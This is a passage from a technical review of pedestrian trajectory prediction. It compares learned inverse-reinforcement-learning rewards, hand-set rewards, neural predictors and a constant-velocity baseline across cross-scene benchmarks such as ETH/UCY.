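It would be simpler to imitate people by copying their *policy*, the rule that gives an action for each situation, as a learned predictor more or less does. The main argument for learning a reward instead is that a reward should still work when the place changes. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in 2000, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes.

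Suppose a pillar in the hall makes everyone turn left after 4 m. A policy copied from their walking may contain little more than "turn left after 4 m", and it will keep turning after the owner removes the pillar. A reward that penalises distance walked and close passes doesn't depend on the pillar, so a planner can maximise it again in the altered hall and find the straight path. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a similar case, and notes that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how noisy the results of actions are, is enough for this advantage to matter.

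Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a learner's average features match the expert's, it gets as much reward as the expert whatever the true weights are, so it doesn't need to find them. This only helps in places where the averages match, though, and an algorithm can only check that where it has recordings.

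Fu and colleagues tested whether a learned reward still works when the environment changes. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner trains to make the two harder to distinguish. The reward is then taken from that network. They trained on a small maze where the route to the goal went round the left side of a wall, then changed the wall so that only the right side was open. A policy copied from the expert failed in the changed maze. A new learner trained with the learned reward consistently reached the goal if the reward depended only on the learner's *state* (here, its position). When the reward could also depend on the action, the new learner headed for the old, blocked route.

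In a second, harder test, Fu and colleagues trained on a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. The copied policy scored −58.8. With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs and scored 130.3. The reward did transfer, but the ant scored less than half of the 315.5 it reached with the true reward. An older method for learning rewards scored about −44 with the ant and did worse than the copied policy in the maze. Fu and colleagues found that this method performed poorly even before anything had changed, so a learned reward isn't guaranteed to transfer if it was learned badly.

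### Many rewards, one behaviour

Both kinds of AIRL reward can explain the behaviour in the original maze, but they lead to different behaviour in the new one. The hall is a simpler case of the same problem. The recordings determine only $w_2 - 2w_1$, so any pair of weights that gives the same value fits them perfectly. In another hall, where the route that avoids the close pass is 14 m long instead of the first hall's 12 m, the difference in reward is $w_2 - 4w_1$, which the recordings don't determine.

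| Price of a metre, $w_1$ | Price of a close pass, $w_2$ | Take the 12 m path (old hall) | Take the 14 m path (new hall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 80% | 77% |
| −0.55 | 0.28 | 80% | 92% |

The gradient method ends up at the last row if both penalties start at zero. Taken literally, that row means that people enjoy every extra metre. More recordings from the old hall would not rule it out, because the fit there is already perfect. A person could easily rule it out by requiring that the penalty per metre not be negative. That would cap the share taking the 14 m path at 80%, but it would not decide between the first two rows.

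A recording from the second hall would reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing more generally that data from several environments do this. For pedestrian models, this is a practical reason to record many different places, even if that means fewer hours in each.

Adding more features won't remove the ambiguity, because of *reward shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

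$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. The best policy stays the same. To see why, let $\gamma = 1$ and let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the exit, so that every metre of progress earns a point. Someone who starts 10 m from the exit collects exactly 10 points of this bonus on any path that reaches it, however winding, since steps away from the exit cost points. The bonus can't change which path is best.

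Shaping, which gives a learner a small reward for each bit of progress, can speed up learning. It becomes harmful when the reward depends on actions and the place changes. For example, stepping left at a certain spot may have earned a bonus because it used to bring the learner closer to the goal. After somebody moves the wall, the bonus remains even if the step no longer helps. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward that depends only on the state avoids this problem, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets a technical condition. For walkers, the first condition is doubtful if the state is only a position, because people may also dislike sharp turns or sudden stops.

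Ng and Russell recognised the ambiguity and began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact extent of the ambiguity for the noisy kinds of rationality that most current methods assume. Even with unlimited data, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and one other change, which they call *S′-redistribution*. This moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

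Two reward functions can predict the same behaviour in the recorded crowd but different behaviour in a denser one. Suppose a walker steps into a gap and, one time in ten in the recordings, it closes and the walker bumps into somebody. One reward function gives 0 points if the gap stays open and −10 for a bump. Another gives −2 if it stays open and +8 for a bump. Both average −1, so both predict the same behaviour. In a denser crowd where half the gaps close, the first averages −5 and the second +3, and a simulated walker with the second reward function would seek collisions.

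Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the learning method can't detect such redistribution, the learned reward could imply practically anything about any action to which the new environment responds differently. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, and not on the outcome of the step. People can also exclude the absurd reward by requiring bumps to have a negative weight. Somebody has to specify these restrictions because the data can't rule out the unwanted rewards.

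### If the assumed walker is wrong

So far the recorded people have behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes. Suppose instead that 30 of the 80 people who took the longer path were following the person in front. Of the 70 who made a choice, 50 took the longer path and 20 the direct one, so the correct value of $w_2 - 2w_1$ is $\ln(50/20) \approx 0.92$. An algorithm that doesn't account for following will still estimate 1.39 and overstate how much people dislike close passes.

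Some such mistakes do no damage. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that it doesn't matter if the algorithm misjudges how noisy people's choices are, because this scales all the weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a model of noisy choice tolerates many kinds of error, while a model of perfect optimality tolerates none.

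Skalse and Abate measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order). If the assumed discount differs even slightly from the true one, the error in the learned reward can reach 0.5. Shaping causes this. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1,000 in a doorway and 0 elsewhere, and the assumed discount is 0.99. If the true discount is also 0.99, the shaping cancels out and has no effect on behaviour. If the true discount is 0.98, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves a bonus of ten points per step for standing in the doorway. A larger $\Phi$ would produce the same bonus from a smaller error in the discount.

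They proved the same for errors about how the environment responds to actions. Crowd models always contain such errors. In Baghi and Dudek's simulator, for instance, the other pedestrians follow their recorded paths, so they never make room for the learner as real people would.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so I would not read them as typical errors in a model with four sensible features. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the allowed rewards might avoid some of them. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Learning the model of behaviour from data doesn't easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose work they also discuss, proved that an algorithm that favours simple explanations can't reliably use the same recordings to learn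 both people's rewards and their departures from rationality.

If the only aim is to imitate people where they were recorded, a wrong reward that produces the right paths is good enough. The error matters when somebody uses the reward in a new place, which was the main reason for learning one.

### What people still write by hand

Designers also make many of the decisions that go into a "learned" reward. The two neural rewards for social navigation described above are among the more flexible ones, but their designers still chose the following.

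| Choice | Baghi and Dudek | Kathuria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Collision risk from nearby people, using circles of 0.65 m and 1 m; direction to the goal | Overhead image; past paths; the person's speed and heading; the goal |
| Movement | Any forward speed up to 1.5 m/s, with limited turning | Up, down, left, right or stay, on a grid of 10 cm cells |
| Time | Steps of 0.04 s | Inputs every 0.1 s; ten grid steps ahead |
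| Goal | Last recorded position of the pedestrian whom the learner replaces | Given in advance |

A learned reward can transfer only to a scene that somebody can describe with the same features. Raw images seem to avoid the need for hand-written features, but they can include details that don't affect how people walk. For example, a darker floor changes the image that Kathuria and colleagues' network receives, even if people walk on it in exactly the same way.

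The choice of possible paths also affects the weights, because the maximum entropy formula counts each path separately. Suppose the modeller's grid is fine enough to contain two nearly identical versions of the 12 m path. With $w_2 - 2w_1 = \ln 4$, the model then predicts that 89% of people go the long way. To get back to 80%, the algorithm has to reduce the difference to $\ln 2$, half its earlier value, although nobody's preferences have changed. Ziebart and colleagues made such a choice in their taxi model by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

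The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of the time step. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 4.8 seconds away keeps 30% of its value if steps last 0.04 s and 89% if they last 0.4 s. Step length also affects penalties applied at every step, since someone who spends 0.4 seconds too close to another person incurs the penalty ten times with the shorter step and once with the longer one. Anyone who reuses a learned reward with a different time step has to convert the discount and the per-step penalty.

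Of these inputs, the goal helps the learner most. Baghi and Dudek's learner is given the real pedestrian's final position, which a forecaster at the scene would not have. Ziebart and colleagues showed that the same probabilities can be used in reverse to infer a driver's likely destination from the first part of a trip. A pedestrian model that infers destinations this way has to spread its forecast over several possible exits, so its displacement error isn't comparable with that of a model given the right exit in advance.

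## Which predicts the next few seconds better in an unseen place?

Every network in this section learns to predict movement, not a reward, so the results are not evidence for or against inverse reinforcement learning. The strongest hand-specified model is much simpler than the social force model or RVO, since it only assumes that people keep their current speed and direction. In four comparisons published between 2019 and 2026, it had a lower average error for pedestrians than every network when each model gave a single forecast. Recent networks do clearly better when each model gives twenty forecasts and only the best is scored.

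The *constant velocity model* takes a pedestrian's last two recorded positions, usually 0.4 s apart, and repeats the step between them:

$$\hat{p}_{t+k} = p_t + k\,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

If someone moved 0.5 m in the last observed step, the model puts them 6 m further along the same line after twelve steps. It needs no training and doesn't account for walls, destinations or other people. It also doesn't smooth its input, so a 2 cm error in the last observed step grows to 24 cm by the end of the forecast.

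### A straight line against the networks of 2019

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, put this model through the standard cross-scene test on the ETH and UCY recordings, with 3.2 s observed and 4.8 s predicted. Its rivals included a plain LSTM (the type of recurrent network inside Social LSTM), a recurrent network called RED that ignores neighbours, and SR-LSTM, which repeatedly revises each person's forecast using those of the people nearby. The SR-LSTM figures come from that model's own paper. These are the average displacement errors in metres:

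| Test scene | Constant velocity | RED | SR-LSTM | Plain LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 2.91 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Univ | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| **Average** | **0.39** | **0.44** | **0.45** | **0.99** |
| Average without Hotel | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The constant-velocity model also had the lowest average final error, 0.83 m against 0.91 m for RED. A constant-acceleration model more than doubled the average displacement error, to 0.84 m, because that model extends any slight change of speed for nearly five seconds.

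Most of constant velocity's lead comes from one scene, Hotel. Without it, constant velocity is ahead of RED by about 1 cm, and the plain LSTM looks mediocre rather than very poor.

### What went wrong at the Hotel

In the Hotel recordings most people walk up and down the picture, while in the other scenes most walk across it. A network trained on the other scenes therefore sees few people walking vertically. Schöller and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned the usual direction in their training scenes as a general rule, even though they were given no information about the surroundings. Absolute coordinates make this easier because a range of coordinates can correspond to a corner of a training scene where people always turn the same way, but the same coordinates mean something else in a new scene.

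To test this, they retrained RED and a simple feed-forward network (one without memory) twice. In the first retraining, they replaced positions with steps, so the networks received only how far a person had moved from one position to the next. In the second, they also rotated each training path by a random angle, which removed any preferred direction.

| Training | Feed-forward, Hotel | Feed-forward, average | RED, Hotel | RED, average |
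|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 1.59 | 0.74 | 1.59 | 0.79 |
| Steps only | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Steps and random rotations | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| *Constant velocity, for comparison* | *0.27* | *0.39* | *0.27* | *0.39* |

(RED did better than 1.59 m at the Hotel in the main comparison because there the researchers followed its developers' own training recipe, including their data augmentation.)

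The constant-velocity model's lead over the feed-forward network shrank from 0.35 m to 0.03 m, with no extra recordings. More than nine-tenths of the original lead therefore came from how the network had been trained.

The direction of walking is a *spurious cue* because it helps prediction in the places where the recordings were made but misleads elsewhere. The constant-velocity model can't pick up this cue, since its formula has no parameter for a preferred direction. Training on rotated recordings teaches the network not to rely on a preferred direction either.

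### History and neighbours

Constant velocity uses two positions, while the networks had eight. After fixing the training, Schöller and colleagues retrained both networks on shorter and shorter histories. With only the latest step, the feed-forward network's average error was 0.41 m, against 0.42 m with the full history, and RED's was 0.40 m against 0.41 m. Differences this small could easily come from chance in the training. The researchers also measured how strongly each past step influenced the forecast, and the latest step accounted for 68% of the influence in the feed-forward network and 80% in RED. Older steps add little because consecutive steps are so alike.

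More surprisingly, information about neighbours did not improve the networks' predictions. When the networks also received the past positions of the twelve nearest people, their errors rose to 0.47 m and 0.45 m. Even with the neighbours' *true future* positions, which no real forecaster could have, both networks had an error of 0.44 m, no better than with no information about neighbours.

Schöller and colleagues leave open whether other people hardly affect the average path in these scenes or the networks failed to learn their effect. One of their examples favours the second explanation, because a network given the positions of some people standing still predicted a path straight into them. So the result is weak evidence that interactions don't matter, and no evidence about dense crowds, where people have much less room to walk in a straight line.

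### Twenty guesses

The papers on two other networks, Social GAN and SoPhie, scored only the best of twenty forecasts for each person. For comparison, Schöller and colleagues also made twenty constant-velocity forecasts, turning each line by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. For someone who walks 6 m, a line 25 degrees off ends about 2.5 m to the side, so the fan of twenty lines covers a good share of the places where that person could end up.

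The fan had an average error of 0.28 m, against 0.32 m for Social GAN and 0.54 m for SoPhie (the last figure again from the model's own paper). But Social GAN did better on three of the five test sets: Zara1 (0.18 m against 0.24 m), Zara2 (0.18 m against 0.21 m) and Univ (0.26 m against 0.34 m). It did much worse on ETH and Hotel. The two Zara wins are weaker evidence than the win on Univ, because the Zara sets share a scene.

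### The social force model does worse

Korbmacher and Tordeux's review seems to support the opposite conclusion. They collected six studies that ran both the social force model and Social LSTM: two by Fernando and colleagues, and one each by the teams of Alahi, Cheng, Hasan and Song.

| Study | Social force, ADE / FDE (m) | Social LSTM, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Alahi | 0.39 / 0.60 | 0.27 / 0.61 |
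| Fernando (first) | 3.24 / 4.86 | 1.76 / 3.51 |
| Fernando (second) | 1.50 / 2.46 | 1.10 / 1.89 |
| Cheng | 0.37 / 1.27 | 0.67 / 3.10 |
| Hasan | 4.28 / 7.63 | 0.97 / 2.08 |
| Song | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.25 / 0.22 |

Social LSTM had the lower average error in five of the six comparisons and the lower final error in four. The individual results are more informative than any average of them, because Hasan's study dominates the mean. (The review gives a mean gap of 105% in ADE, but the percentages in its table average about 95%.) The studies used different recordings and forecast lengths, so errors can be compared fairly only within each row. Still, the social force model's error was 4.28 m in one study and 0.37 m in another, which suggests that the teams may not have set it up equally carefully.

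The figures for Social LSTM are no steadier, varying ninefold between papers. At the Hotel alone they range from 0.05 m to 0.79 m. Constant velocity's 0.27 m falls inside that range, so which model predicts better there depends on which paper's figure is used.

The review and the constant velocity results don't conflict, because their hand-specified models are so different. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists errors for both kinds of model on the five ETH and UCY sets. The average error is 1.06 m for the social force model, 0.77 m for Social LSTM and 0.52 m for constant velocity. Rules that add acceleration or a rate of turn to constant velocity also did worse than constant velocity alone. The rule that beats the networks assumes almost nothing, so these results don't support any theory of how people avoid each other.

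### The same test with later networks

*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) repeated the cross-scene test with five networks, four of them newer than those above. The errors are again averages in metres.

| Model | One forecast | Best of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.52 | not tested |
| Trajectron++ | 0.56 | 0.27 |
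| Social-Implicit | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Social GAN | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| AgentFormer | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Y-Net | 1.12 | 0.40 |

When each model made a single forecast, the constant-velocity model had the lowest average displacement error (ADE) in all five scenes. Trajectron++ came close and had a lower final error at ETH (2.12 m against 2.23 m). The Y-Net figures deserve less weight because the team couldn't reproduce that network's published results.

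Constant velocity itself did worse here than in 2019 (0.52 m against 0.39 m), mostly because its error at ETH was 1.00 m instead of 0.58 m. The formula involves no training, so the difference must come from the recordings or from how each team cut them into samples. Schöller and colleagues accepted samples with as few as two future positions, which may explain part of the difference because shorter forecasts are easier.

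The single-forecast test also penalises networks designed to give many forecasts. Some of them draw their single forecast at random from their predicted distribution. Suppose a walker's final position follows a bell curve around some point. Guessing at random from that curve gives an average error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as always guessing the middle, or 41% more, even if the network has learned the distribution perfectly. Social-Implicit, which doesn't select its most likely path, did 41% worse than constant velocity. The exact match is probably a coincidence, but it suggests that the way of choosing the forecast could account for much of that gap.

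People who stand still account for another part of the difference in performance. Uhlemann and colleagues found that the networks tended to predict that a motionless person would walk off, and they consider this the main cause. A constant-velocity model automatically predicts that such people will stay where they are, but it never predicts that someone will set off. None of the networks predicted the sudden change in the example the team examined either.

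With twenty guesses, the networks predict better than constant velocity. The right-hand column has no entry for constant velocity, but Zhao and colleagues give 0.47 m for a version that samples, on data where the plain version also scores 0.52 m. AgentFormer's error is half that of the sampling version. Even if sampling had helped as much as it did in 2019, when it cut the error by 28%, constant velocity would still have had an error of about 0.37 m.

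Newer networks have extended this lead. MoFlow, a 2025 model, reaches 0.20 m. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* lists LMTraj-SUP, which uses a language model, at 0.22 m on average and 0.12 m at the Hotel. The networks of 2019 did poorly at the Hotel, but it is now one of the scenes that networks predict best.

One recent result would also overturn the single-forecast ranking, if it does come from single forecasts. Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, report an ADE of 0.29 m in the cross-scene test for TrajMamba, a small network that receives steps instead of positions. That is much better than either published figure for constant velocity, which they didn't run themselves. They state that every model in their comparison made one forecast. However, a caption in the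 paper describes the best prediction among several samples, and their figure for a rival network, Social-STGCNN, is the one that Zhao and colleagues list as a best-of-twenty score.

### New cities and new datasets

Leaving out one of five scenes is a fairly easy test, because the camera angle, frame rate and tracking method stay much the same. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, changed all of these except the frame rate. They replayed more than four hours of sensor recordings from drives in central Tartu, Estonia, through a self-driving car's software. The four networks had learned from overhead video, but here they received paths that the software had pieced together, with errors, from the car's laser scanners.

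| Model | One forecast (m) | Best of five (m) | Best of ten (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | not tested | not tested |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | too slow |

Constant velocity again had the lowest error with one forecast, and PECNet and MUSE-VAE couldn't match it even with five. GATraj easily beat it when allowed several forecasts, but constant velocity was allowed only one. MUSE-VAE, the only network that used a map, did worst. Zabolotnii and colleagues conclude that even what a network learns from a simple map is hard to transfer to another place, as with the walking directions at the Hotel.

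*Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, November 2026) compares an LSTM with a constant-velocity model, reporting pedestrians and vehicles separately. The LSTM was trained on street recordings from six American cities and predicted six seconds ahead. For pedestrians, its error was 7.6% higher than the constant-velocity model's when it received ten positions a second, and 24.4% higher when it received one. For vehicles at ten positions a second, its error was 30% lower. The study didn't test prediction in an unseen place, and the LSTM may have done worse on pedestrians simply because it treated them like vehicles. A single network learned to predict all road users, its input didn't identify their type, and 92% of those in the test were vehicles.

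In the same study, the constant-velocity model's error for vehicles rises from 4.65 m to 8.35 m if it uses the average velocity over the past five seconds instead of the velocity at the last step. Both versions are called constant velocity, but the averaged one is a much easier baseline for a network to beat.

Networks can also depend on the format of their training data. Gadzhiev and Morochko had trained their LSTM on ten positions a second. When they gave it one a second, it still treated each step as a tenth of a second's movement, so everyone appeared to move ten times too fast and the average error was 38 m. Filling in the missing positions along straight lines reduced the error to 4.18 m. Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *OmniTraj*, dealt with a similar problem by giving the network the frame rate as an extra input. Their network, trained on ten datasets, had errors of 1.01 and 0.93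 on two datasets not used in training, against 3.40 and 3.58 for an earlier network of the same kind. They didn't compare it with constant velocity.

Zhao and colleagues made such a comparison and added a third kind of competitor, short prediction programs written by a language model. Starting from constant velocity, they had the model write programs, score them on the ETH and UCY recordings, and combine and revise the best ones. One resulting program makes ten of its twenty guesses by extending the person's recent motion with some noise. In the other ten, the person curves, avoids neighbours or slows down. They then tested the programs and several networks on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which had not been used to develop any of them. All scores are ADE for the best of twenty guesses, in pixels for the drone footage.

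| Model | ETH and UCY (m) | Stanford Drone Dataset (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| TrajEvo's evolved programs | 0.35 | 12.6 |
| EigenTrajectory (network) | 0.21 | 14.6 |
| Constant velocity, sampled | 0.47 | 16.3 |
| MoFlow (network) | 0.20 | 17.3 |

MoFlow's drone score comes from one of its five training sets. The network with the lowest error on familiar data did worse than a fan of straight lines on unfamiliar data, although its final error was still lower (27.6 pixels against 31.8). EigenTrajectory beat the fan on both measures, so networks don't always lose when the dataset changes. The evolved programs beat both networks. People can read these programs but didn't write them, so their success supports short, simple programs more than it supports human expertise. *Schrödinger's Cat* reports that a far more general network, which models how everything in a video moves, roughly equals Social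 LSTM on the drone footage without any training in prediction, but doesn't yet beat recent specialised networks.

Whether a model should be tested on one forecast or twenty depends on who needs the forecast. Zabolotnii and colleagues point out that extra guesses can hurt a self-driving car. If one guess in ten has a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car may brake for somebody who stays on the pavement, and a best-of-ten score doesn't penalise the nine bad guesses. *PRISA* (2026), which presents a system for judging how dangerous road junctions are, reports that constant velocity was competitive at every site tested because most traffic there goes straight. The system uses a network instead because its measure of risk needs a probability for each possible path, which a single straight line doesn't provide.

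## What happened when learned rewards met hand-set ones directly?

In the studies below, the learned reward did at least as well as the hand-set one, and usually better, sometimes in places its training data didn't cover. Neural predictors, by contrast, repeatedly did worse than straight-line extrapolation when they were allowed only one forecast. The learned and hand-set rewards nearly always differed in more than where their weights came from, though, so it is hard to tell how much of each improvement is due to learning.

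None of these studies meets all the conditions of a clean test. Such a test would compare two simulated walkers with the same features, planner and information about where they are going. A person would choose the weights for one, and an algorithm would fit the weights for the other. Both would then walk through a place that neither the person nor the algorithm had seen.

### One planner, two rewards

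Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues came close to a direct comparison in *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*. They were developing a robot guide for crowded tourist sites such as the Royal Alcázar in Seville, and wanted it to move among visitors as people do. Their reward depends on how far away the nearest person in front is, in what direction, and which way that person is heading. They used a Gaussian process to learn the shape of the reward from pedestrians in the ETH and Hotel recordings.

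The hand-set reward came from *proxemics*, the study of how much space people like to keep around them. It penalises the robot for entering a bell-shaped zone around a person, with a spread of 1.2 m in front, 0.8 m at the sides and 0.6 m behind. The robot used the same planning algorithm with each reward, so any difference in behaviour came from the reward.

At each recorded position, Ramón-Vigo and colleagues compared the speed that the planner chose with the speed at which the real person walked. These are the average errors in m/s:

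| Test | Learned reward | Personal-space cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested in scene A | 0.267 | 0.363 |
| Trained and tested in scene B | 0.329 | 0.371 |
| Scenes swapped, one way | 0.300 | 0.367 |
| Scenes swapped, the other way | 0.255 | 0.279 |

With the scenes swapped, the learned reward led by 0.067 and 0.024 m/s, which are small amounts for a planner that could only pick from eight speeds about 0.2 m/s apart. The standard deviations are also near 0.2 m/s, but they measure how much the errors vary from case to case, not how uncertain the averages are. With 100 independent test cases, each average would be uncertain by about 0.02 m/s, so the larger lead would probably be real and the smaller one might not be.

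The personal-space cost's results are another reason for caution. This cost needs no training, so its error in a given scene should stay about the same regardless of what data the learned reward was trained on. But its error in scene B was 0.371 m/s in the experiment above and 0.269 m/s in another, where the learned reward had trained on both scenes. This unexplained difference is larger than any of the learned reward's leads.

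Changing the scene was also a mild test. Ramón-Vigo and colleagues call the two scenes "quite similar", and in a separate comparison the reward learned in scene A fitted scene B better than the reward learned in scene B did (0.254 against 0.297 m/s). The features probably helped the reward transfer, because they describe the other person from the walker's point of view. It therefore makes no difference whether people walk up the picture or across it, a change that misled the neural predictors at the Hotel. The personal-space cost has the same advantage.

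The planner restarted from the person's next recorded position after every comparison, so errors could not build up. A robot that drifted slightly to the left at each step would have had almost no added error. The reward also covered only one neighbour. When Ramón-Vigo and colleagues summed its values over everyone nearby, the error in the last test in the table rose from 0.255 to 0.303 m/s.

### A walker that failed to learn

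In Baghi and Dudek's experiment, a learned neural reward outperformed a hand-set one. They trained the neural reward on one UCY campus recording, then tested it on another campus recording and on the Zara street, with a simulated walker replacing the recorded pedestrians one at a time. A second walker, trained with a hand-set reward, never learned to reach its goal without collisions. It also strayed far from the real pedestrians' paths, while the walker with the learned reward stayed much closer to them.

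The hand-set reward had four parts:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each metre of progress towards the goal | 0.1 |
| Arriving | 1 |
| Each step with the nearest person's centre less than 0.2 m away (contact) | −1 |
| Each step with that distance between 0.2 m and 0.4 m | −0.01 × distance in metres |

As printed, the last penalty is backwards. It takes 0.002 points from a walker at 0.2 m and 0.004 from one at 0.4 m. This may be a misprint, but if the code followed the formula, the penalty could hardly have influenced the walker. In one step of 0.04 s at full speed, the walker earns 0.006 points for progress, more than it loses for brushing past somebody.

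The hand-set reward is unaffected by people more than 0.4 m away, but Baghi and Dudek also scored the walkers on how often they came within 0.5 m and within 1.2 m of anyone. The learned reward's features covered distances up to 1 m, so it could represent most of what this test measured. Its walker intruded on others less often than the real pedestrians had. Baghi and Dudek suggest that this is because real people often walk in groups, while their walker is always alone. The difference makes the reward a less accurate description of people, though a robot designer may welcome fewer intrusions.

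The short reach of the hand-set reward can explain the crowding but not the collisions, since the penalty for one step of contact cancels the reward for ten metres of progress. A failure of training seems a more likely cause of the collisions. Baghi and Dudek trained the walker with the hand-set reward for 400,000 iterations, three times as many as the other walker, and concluded that the learned reward was easier to learn from. They also report that other teams had trained robots successfully with hand-set rewards, including the one on which they based their own.

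An easy way to tell a bad reward from a failure of training is to score the successful walker's paths with the hand-set reward. If they score higher than the failed walker's own paths, the hand-set reward favoured good behaviour and the learner didn't find it. Baghi and Dudek don't report such a check. The distinction is important to anyone asking whether people can write down what walkers want, though it matters little to someone who just needs a working robot and will use the same training algorithm.

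### Written features with learned weights

Gonon and Billard left much less to learning. They wrote all four features themselves: acceleration, departure from the desired velocity, closeness to others, and the smoothed time-to-collision energy. An algorithm fitted the four weights to 22 samples of 4.8 seconds each from a shopping mall. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, by comparison, Fahad, Chen and Guo trained a neural reward on 10 million recorded steps from a mall in Osaka.

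Gonon and Billard then predicted 99 samples from the ETH campus. Both versions of their reward, one using squared acceleration and one using its plain magnitude, were more accurate on average than a constant-velocity model. They counted a collision each time two people's centres came within 0.4 m. The squared version produced 4 collisions, the plain version none and the constant-velocity model 38, while the real pedestrians had 2.

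The learned weights are easy to interpret. With the features scaled to comparable sizes, the weight on time to collision was about 20 times the weight on distance in the squared version and about 7 times in the plain one. This agrees with what Karamouzas and colleagues found using a different method.

This is probably the best evidence that a learned reward with readable features can work in a new place, but there are four reasons not to conclude more from it.

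- *The rival was weak.* Almost any model with a term for collisions should have fewer of them than constant velocity. ORCA would have been a much harder rival.
- *The learned models had information from the future.* Gonon and Billard inferred each campus pedestrian's goal from the direction that the person faced in the later half of their path, and the desired speed from the whole path. If someone was about to turn, the learned models had a hint of it and constant velocity didn't.
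- *The place was not entirely new.* The time-to-collision law came partly from the ETH recordings, so the most important social feature was already fitted to the campus, though the weights weren't.
- *No person chose weights for the same features.* The result therefore can't show whether fitting them was better than guessing.

Choices made by hand also affected the learned weights. Replacing squared acceleration with plain acceleration raised the weight on desired velocity nearly 200-fold relative to the weight on acceleration. When Gonon and Billard smoothed the recorded paths too little before training, the algorithm gave the time-to-collision feature almost no weight.

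Gonon and Billard also tested the plain version on a robotic wheelchair driving about 15 m along a busy university corridor. It completed four of five trials. In the fifth, a supervisor had to stop it when it tried to pass between two stationary people, one of whom hadn't noticed it. Gonon and Billard blame this partly on inaccurate sensing and steering, and partly on the reward's assumption that everyone helps to avoid a collision. Van den Berg and colleagues' written rule makes a similar assumption. Across the trials, pedestrians did more than the robot to avoid collisions, so the four completed runs were partly due to them.

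Gonon and Billard tested only one hand-specified method on the wheelchair, a velocity-obstacle method, and tried it once, against a stationary cylinder. Both it and the learned-reward method steered around the cylinder.

### An older learned reward against social forces

Gonon and Billard also compared their models with an older learned-reward method that predicts the paths of a whole group together. Their models were more accurate for the first four seconds. After that, the older method seemed likely to become more accurate, probably because it is given the exact endpoint of each path in advance.

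The older method's learned reward had already predicted people's paths more accurately than two hand-specified models, the social force model and RVO. The comparison used the Hotel recordings and an hour of recordings of four people walking around a laboratory. It was fairer than most because the method's developers fitted the parameters of both hand-specified models to the same data and gave every model each person's final position. However, the training and test samples came from the same recordings, so the comparison didn't test the models in a new place.

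The developers also showed ten people animations of walkers and asked which were human. The viewers judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, compared with 68% of the learned model's paths and 35% of the social force model's. One likely reason is that the learned model's paths can vary at random between passing on the left and on the right, while the social force model made the same prediction every time.

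Both competing methods here were rules of motion, so the result still doesn't compare learned weights with weights that a person chose for the same reward. Baghi and Dudek say that Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014) made that comparison in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds* and found the learned weights superior. But that paper's abstract describes a comparison of two inverse reinforcement learning methods and several sets of features in large simulations, and doesn't mention manually tuned weights. Fahad and colleagues also cite the work as a comparison of features. Baghi and Dudek may be right, but their one sentence on the study gives no figures, and a better result in simulation wouldn't show how well the weights work with real people.

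### Simulated people with written preferences

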